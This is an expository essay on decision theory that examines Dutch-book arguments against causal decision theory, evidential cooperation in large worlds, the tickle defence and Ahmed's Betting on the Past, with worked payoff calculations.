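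A causalist might answer that people can reasonably change their minds, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this in general. A follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her, but would take both afterwards. EDT is inconsistent in a similar way when the boxes are transparent. Between the two decisions, though, the CDT agent loses her influence over the prediction, and the EDT agent sees the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Ahmed and Huw Price for this kind of defence, and Ahmed's book as an example of defending an inconsistency by arguing that it does not allow a Dutch book. In their own case, nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, and there is a Dutch book.

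Oesterheld and Conitzer devised the two offers and did the calculations themselves. They use Ahmed's work to rule out a simpler design and to answer objections, but they do not rely on his quantum wager.

### Similar arguments on the forums

When Oesterheld announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, he said others had independently made similar arguments. He described a scenario by Stuart Armstrong as almost identical, and said a post by Abram Demski and an unpublished paper by Ahmed contained some of the same ideas.

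In Armstrong's game, a player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If she says the number a predictor expected, she loses 1 unit and plays again. If she says the other number, she gains 3 and the game ends. A follower of CDT always thinks that one of the numbers has at least an even chance of beating the predictor, so she expects to gain at least 1 unit by playing. Against a perfect predictor, she keeps playing and losing for ever. She can learn that the predictor is good at predicting other people, but she never applies this to her own next move.

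In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski avoids the problem of the buyer who foresees the reversal. He adds bets to Death in Damascus. While choosing a city, the agent can pay 1 unit for a ticket that pays 3 if she survives. CDT gives her an even chance of survival, so she values the ticket at 1.5 and buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she realises that Death will find her there. Demski then offers her half a unit if she agrees to pay him 3 if she survives, and she accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so she loses half a unit whether or not she survives. She buys the ticket even if she foresees the later offer, because Demski will make that offer whether or not she buys it, and so the ticket still looks like a gain when she is choosing a city.

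Demski later generalised the argument to any act the agent might perform that CDT and EDT value differently. One commenter objected that an agent who can work out what CDT recommends will know what she is going to do. Demski agreed that the argument does not cover acts she is certain not to perform, but he thought real agents are rarely so certain. He concluded that causal and evidential expectations should agree, but not, as Ahmed would, that one should give up the causal ones.

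### Randomising and staying undecided

The buyer in Adversarial Offer can profit by tossing a coin if the seller cannot foresee the result, and this is many people's first thought. He then finds the money half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents. But CDT never ranks tossing a coin above buying the box that looks better. At most it ranks them equally, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and still loses.

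The seller can still exploit a buyer who always randomises when indifferent. Suppose the seller can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, and empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer goes back to buying the box that looks better.

A causalist could say instead that nobody can predict a true follower of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Ahmed's eighth chapter, which discusses such claims, and add an example from computing. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its source code, she can predict it perfectly. If the causalist were right, no such program could follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unacceptable, and they want a decision theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, including AI systems.

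Ratificationists modify CDT by requiring that a choice still look best once the agent knows he will make it. In Adversarial Offer, none of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he knows he will take box 1, the money is probably in box 2, and vice versa. If he knows he will buy nothing, there is probably money in both. Choosing between the boxes by tossing a fair, unpredictable coin would pass. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, in which case no choice would pass.

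The best objection in the forum comments to this last step was that punishing an agent for randomising is unfair in the same way as punishing him for following a particular theory. The commenter argued that a predictor should be able to respond only to what the agent does, or at most to a finite number of samples from his probabilities. Oesterheld answered that the probabilities with which someone acts are part of his behaviour. But he acknowledged that, under the commenter's restriction, there is always some way of randomising that ratificationists can accept, so his argument would not work against them. The objection does little to defend ordinary CDT, which does not require randomising, and nothing to defend a deterministic program.

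Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. His version of CDT recommends an option only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, after the buyer has taken account of what he is inclined to do. None of the three options meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict what the buyer will end up choosing, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than a follower of EDT and has no reason to pay the 20 cents.

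Schwarz thinks that if the seller can foresee it, buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that rationality has no advice to give. In that case, paying the 20 cents could make sense for a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday. This seems to me the strongest causalist reply, because it removes the recommendation that costs the buyer money, but unlike EDT it still gives him no reason to keep his dollar.

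### Choosing policies and playing safe

Another repair is to have the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday. Whatever the boxes contain, refusing both offers is better than paying the 20 cents, so he no longer pays. But the repair doesn't help in the basic Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice, so he still loses an average of 25 cents there.

It also makes the advice depend on trivial details. Suppose that someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she would have committed herself to taking one box, so she should take one box on Saturday, apparently just because she had a decision to make about a peppermint. Oesterheld and Conitzer also see no clear answer to what happens if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his decision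 theory, makes Monday's choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities for the boxes, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he keeps his dollar. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so this repair preserves causal dominance. However, it requires giving up the principle that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets.

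Ordinary risk aversion may help too. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a risk-neutral buyer, and say their case closely resembles one by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the risky option in Spencer and Wells's case only if the agent is risk-neutral. But in Adversarial Offer, a more accurate seller could raise the prize. If she were right 99 per cent of the time, she could put $90 in the boxes and still make an average of 10 cents. A follower of CDT would then see at least an even chance of $90 for $1, which only an extremely cautious person would refuse.

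Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a 2012 article in which Ahmed criticises the motivation for some repairs to causal decision theory (CDT) that keep causal dominance. They call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", which does not rule out a substantially modified version of CDT.

### Yankees v Red Sox

Evidentialists can lose money too. In Frank Arntzenius's baseball case, a perfect predictor tells a bettor before each bet whether she will win it. An evidentialist then always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while always backing the Yankees would earn her an average of 70 cents.

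Ahmed compares this to a case he calls Check-up. Every Monday people can pay for a medical check-up, with these payoffs:

| | Goes to the doctor | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Turns out to be ill | 0 | −1 |
| Turns out to be well | 1 | 2 |

People tend to go for a check-up when they already feel unwell, so 90 per cent of those who go are ill that week, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. On average, people who go get 0.1 and people who stay at home get 1.7. But someone who has been fainting all weekend should still go, because she is almost certainly ill, and someone who is ill gets 0 by going and −1 by staying at home. The averages are irrelevant to her because she knows something more specific. Ahmed argues that the predictor's announcement makes the long-run averages irrelevant to the bettor in the same way.

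Drescher, who summarised Ahmed's book on an online forum, objects that the two cases differ because the announcement depends on how the bettor bets, whereas fainting fits do not depend on whether the patient later goes to the doctor. Over the same series of games, someone who always backs the Yankees is told nine times in ten that she will win, while someone who always backs the Red Sox is told nine times in ten that she will lose. The evidentialist gets so much bad news because of how she responds to it.

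Drescher is right about the difference, but Ahmed can still say that each bet is the best one available given what the bettor has heard. As with XOR Blackmail, the disagreement is about whether to assess single choices or whole policies.

The baseball case is also less damaging to EDT in one respect than Adversarial Offer is to CDT, because the bettor has to back one team or the other. If she could sit out a game, she would follow EDT by doing so whenever she heard she was going to lose, whereas a buyer who follows CDT purchases a box even though he is free to leave.

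In a closer parallel to the 20-cent opt-out, the bettor could pay 20 cents not to hear the announcement. EDT would recommend paying, because without the announcement she would back the Yankees and average 50 cents after the fee. Yet she would be 20 cents better off in every game if she listened and backed the Yankees anyway. She still makes money on average, and the announcement would have changed her evidence, which Oesterheld and Conitzer think is the kind of event that can excuse an inconsistency. But like the buyer on Monday, she pays to avoid a choice that her own theory would recommend.

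## Cooperation with distant agents and the dispute over Betting on the Past

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a use for evidential reasoning that requires a very large universe but no predictor. He argued that we should promote the values of agents we will never meet, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere promote ours. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and its supporters now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, hosts the paper on its website.

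### From a donation game to the multiverse

The argument starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which earns the player $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

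If the players are exact copies in identical situations, they will all choose alike, so EDT recommends cooperating. Even if they are not copies, EDT still recommends cooperating as long as doing so raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

If the universe is infinite, or if there are many universes, then somewhere there will be agents who think about such choices much as we do. We cannot affect them, but some of them care about what happens outside their own region, and we can do things here that they would value.

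Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is little suffering left. She can either achieve 1 more unit of what she values or produce 100 units for agents who value things like art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art and misery, and she could relieve the misery while giving up little herself. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's.

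Agents can cooperate in this way even if the ones they help do not help them in return. In another of Oesterheld's games, the players form a long line, and each can give $5 to the people behind her or keep $2. Players cannot repay the people in front of them, so ordinary reciprocity is impossible. But a player who does not know her place in the line probably has someone in front of her, and her choice is evidence of what that person did. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should all promote the same weighted sum of their values, each in her own part of the universe.

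We know very little about what distant agents value. Oesterheld therefore thinks one of the best things we could do is ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, since they would be better at working out whom to help and how.

### How much correlation is enough

EDT needs very little correlation when the stakes are lopsided, as in Ahmed's Prisoners' Dilemma, where a player can take $1,000 but gets $1,000,000 only if the other player leaves hers. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Under EDT, the options are worth:

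Leave it: p × $1,000,000

Take it: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Leaving the money is better when (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which is true when *p* is above 50.05 per cent.

Oesterheld gives a general version of this condition. If helping costs an agent *c*, and the other agent's help is worth *b* to her, she should help when:

[P(other helps | I help) − P(other helps | I don't)] × b > c

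In Ahmed's case the difference in brackets is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If each agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, the difference is 0.6, and the help received must be worth at least five-thirds as much as the help given.

The benefits add up across many agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that helping means giving up 1 unit and raises each distant agent's probability of helping by 0.001, and that each such act of help is worth 0.01 units. Each agent then adds 0.00001 units to the expected benefit, so helping is worthwhile if there are more than 100,000 of them. Adding a much larger number of agents who ignore such arguments would not change the total, provided that helping them too did not require giving up more.

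Cooperating with distant agents looks like a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward, which many people distrust. Oesterheld replies that even if you have only a small influence on each agent, you can still be almost certain to influence many. Similarly, if one ball in a thousand is blue and you draw a million at random, you will almost certainly draw many blue ones. The post *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and answers written for online forums, accepts that the worry would be justified if you would probably influence nobody and had a slight chance of influencing everybody.

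A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure these correlations. Oesterheld expects a full answer to depend on unsolved problems in decision theory and in how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The correlations could be negative, in which case helping would be evidence that others would not help. He points out that this is limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. In a group of *n* agents who each either help or don't, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large. This rules out strong negative correlation across a large group, but it does not show that the correlations are positive, and Oesterheld is unsure how much weight to give the argument.

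Real agents also face different options, and it may be unclear which options count as cooperating. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. It answers that very different agents could still make the same general commitment, to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This seems plausible for agents who have already thought about ECL, but it leaves open how they would agree on which values to combine and how to weight them.

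### What the paper takes from Ahmed

Oesterheld cites Ahmed nine times, mostly for background. He recommends the 2014 book as an introduction to Newcomb-like problems and lists it as a source for EDT. He cites its fourth chapter for the already familiar idea of cooperation between similar agents, and for large elections as a realistic case where EDT and CDT might disagree. Three more citations concern what a choice is evidence of when it is made for a particular reason. Of the other two, one concerns how rarely evidential reasoning matters on Earth, and the other is to Ahmed's 2012 article with Huw Price, in a discussion of commitments.

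The argument for ECL does not depend on any of these citations. Oesterheld had the idea after a conversation with a colleague, Lukas Gloor, and tried to stay neutral among all the decision theories that support cooperating with similar agents.

Oesterheld's most important citation of Ahmed concerns life on Earth, where he agrees that realistic cases of EDT and CDT disagreeing are rare. There are relatively few people on Earth, and they usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. They also tend to have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. Oesterheld turned to the multiverse because these conditions do not hold there, so ECL is partly a response to Ahmed's finding that realistic disagreements between the two theories are rare.

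Oesterheld also considers whether people already reason in this way. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 97 per cent of players in a Prisoners' Dilemma defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when told nothing. This would make sense if some players treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence is useless once they know what the other did. But psychologists usually attribute the pattern to irrationality, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. If he is right, the decisions of someone who takes ECL seriously are not much correlated with the average person's.

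Oesterheld and Ahmed disagree about commitments. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably predicts the players' choices in Hofstadter's game and tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That player's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends defecting. If everyone hears such a prediction, nearly everyone defects. Oesterheld argues that the player should cooperate anyway, because she would have committed herself to doing so before she heard the prediction. Ahmed rejects this kind of reasoning when he recommends taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A follower of Ahmed could still accept ECL, but only while she knew sufficiently little about what the distant agents do.

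### Why the tickle defence need not undermine ECL

Ellery Eells's version of the tickle defence would count against ECL, because an agent who already knew her own beliefs and desires would learn nothing about distant agents by helping them.

Oesterheld replies with a distinction that he and Johannes Treutlein had drawn. In medical cases such as the Smoking Lesion, a gene or lesion causes both the illness and the choice. But similar agents' choices can correlate without a common cause, because the agents decide by similar methods. If one agent's reasoning leads it to cooperate, any other agent who reasons in exactly the same way will cooperate too.

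The distinction matters because Susan can notice her urge before she decides whether to smoke, but someone deciding whether to cooperate may know all her desires and beliefs and still not know what she will conclude from them. That conclusion is her evidence about the other agents, and she doesn't have it until she finishes deliberating. If she could already predict her choice from what she knew about herself, she would learn much less about them by making it.

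The distinction is less clear for a lesion that affects the reasoning itself, where the tickle defence fails and EDT takes the correlation into account. Some other theories avoid this result by ignoring common causes. Oesterheld says that Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT and Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory both recommend cooperating with similar agents but disregarding correlations that come from genes.

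Oesterheld also defends EDT directly, using a case in which a gene causes both gum chewing and throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses, but people who chew it get them more often because they tend to have the gene. Suppose someone reads a study showing this and abstains because she thinks EDT requires it. The people in the study had no such reason for abstaining, so her choice is little evidence of whether she has the gene. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on. Oesterheld refers readers to Ahmed's book for a full discussion.

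The same reasoning limits ECL. If someone helps distant agents because she accepts the argument for ECL, her choice is no evidence about what agents who have never heard of the argument, or who think it is silly, will do. Oesterheld accepts this and concludes that cooperators can exclude such agents without losing any benefit. The illustration above should therefore count only the agents who take this kind of argument seriously, who may be a tiny fraction of the total.

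### Kollin's case against CDT

Oesterheld's paper mostly assumes that CDT is wrong. Sylvester Kollin wrote the part of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that argues for this, and he relies on Ahmed much more than Oesterheld does. He cites Ahmed for the argument that one-boxers end up richer and for the tickle defence. He also cites an unpublished manuscript by Ahmed, along with Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, to show that CDT is exploitable. A note to the post calls Dicing with Death an even more damning problem for CDT. Another concedes that the tickle defence does not help with XOR Blackmail, but refers readers to Ahmed's 2021 book for a defence of EDT in that case.

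Kollin also quotes Ahmed's distinction between statistical correlations and an agent's own conditional probabilities. EDT uses only the conditional probabilities, which helps in the medical cases but makes ECL harder to apply. There are no statistics about distant civilisations, so an agent has to estimate how much her choice should change her expectations about them, with almost nothing to check the estimate against.

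The post cites an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that even modest confidence in EDT may be enough to justify helping distant agents, so it does not ask readers to reject CDT outright. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives EDT a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that helping loses 1 unit of value if CDT is right but gains 1,000 if EDT is. If she can compare the two theories on a single scale, helping has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 1, or 99.1 units. The post expresses unease about using this argument on someone almost certain of CDT, because the same reasoning could justify acting on nearly any absurd view. Kollin's arguments are therefore needed to make readers less confident in CDT.

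### Betting on the Past

Kollin's main example of clearly bad advice from CDT is Ahmed's Betting on the Past. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition on it, and the agent must accept one of two bets. The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. The payoffs are:

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

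Suppose that she is confident that the past determines what she does. She cannot affect the past, so CDT requires her to hold it fixed while she compares the bets. If *q* is her probability that the proposition is true, CDT values them as follows:

Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past cannot have caused her to take Bet 2, so the proposition is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, the proposition is true and she wins 1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2.

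In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, all four outcomes can happen, and a two-boxer can hope to be one of the few who get $1,001,000. In Betting on the Past, nobody can win 10 or lose 10, yet these outcomes make Bet 1 look better under CDT. The causalist can still say, as in Newcomb's problem, that someone who takes Bet 1 was already in a bad position and would have done worse with Bet 2. This reply is harder to accept when she knew beforehand that Bet 1 would lose and Bet 2 would win.

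One commenter on the post could not see why CDT would recommend Bet 1. He read the proposition on the slip as amounting to "you will take bet 2". On that reading, taking Bet 2 makes the proposition true and taking Bet 1 makes it false, so a causalist would take Bet 2.

He would be right if the slip said that, but the proposition on Bob's slip is about the state of the world before she chose, which her choice does not cause. A causalist who said that her choice makes this proposition true would have to explain why one-boxing does not also make it true that the predictor put a million dollars in the box. If the past determines her choice, the proposition on the slip and the one he describes are true or false together, but CDT treats them differently because she can cause only one of them to be true.

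James Joyce has questioned whether Betting on the Past is a genuine decision problem. If the agent is certain that the past has settled which bet she will take, it is unclear in what sense both bets are open to her. But many philosophers think that people make real choices even if determinism is true, and a causalist who agrees with them needs some other reason to set the case aside.

Brian Hedden accepts Ahmed's verdict and gives up strict CDT. He distinguishes what an act would cause from what would be the case if the agent performed it. If determinism is true and she had chosen differently, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, although her choice would not have caused the difference. So if she took Bet 1, the past would not have been such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Hedden's theory therefore recommends Bet 2 without treating her choice as evidence.

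Ahmed's companion case, Betting on the Laws, is aimed at causalists who think that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been different and the past the same. The agent bets for or against a deterministic system of laws that she firmly believes in. Suppose the laws hold and she bets on them. She wins, but if she had bet against them they would have been false, so she would have won that bet too. If she instead bets against them, she loses, and she would also have lost by betting on them, because they would then have been false. On this view the two bets are equally good, although she should obviously bet on the laws.

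Drescher doubts that this case shows more than that CDT is indifferent between the bets. He is right if the agent is certain of the laws. But if she doubts them even slightly, betting against them does better where they are false and no worse where they are true, so this reasoning favours the bet she thinks she will almost certainly lose.

Drescher also doubts that Betting on the Past favours EDT in particular, and Hedden's position supports this doubt. FDT presumably recommends Bet 2 as well, because the proposition being bet on concerns what the agent's decision procedure was going to produce.

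This limits how far the case supports ECL. Someone could take Bet 2 for Hedden's reason and still refuse to help distant agents, because that reason does not imply that those agents would have acted differently if she had. To get from Betting on the Past to ECL, she would also have to accept that the similarity between her reasoning and theirs is by itself a reason to act.
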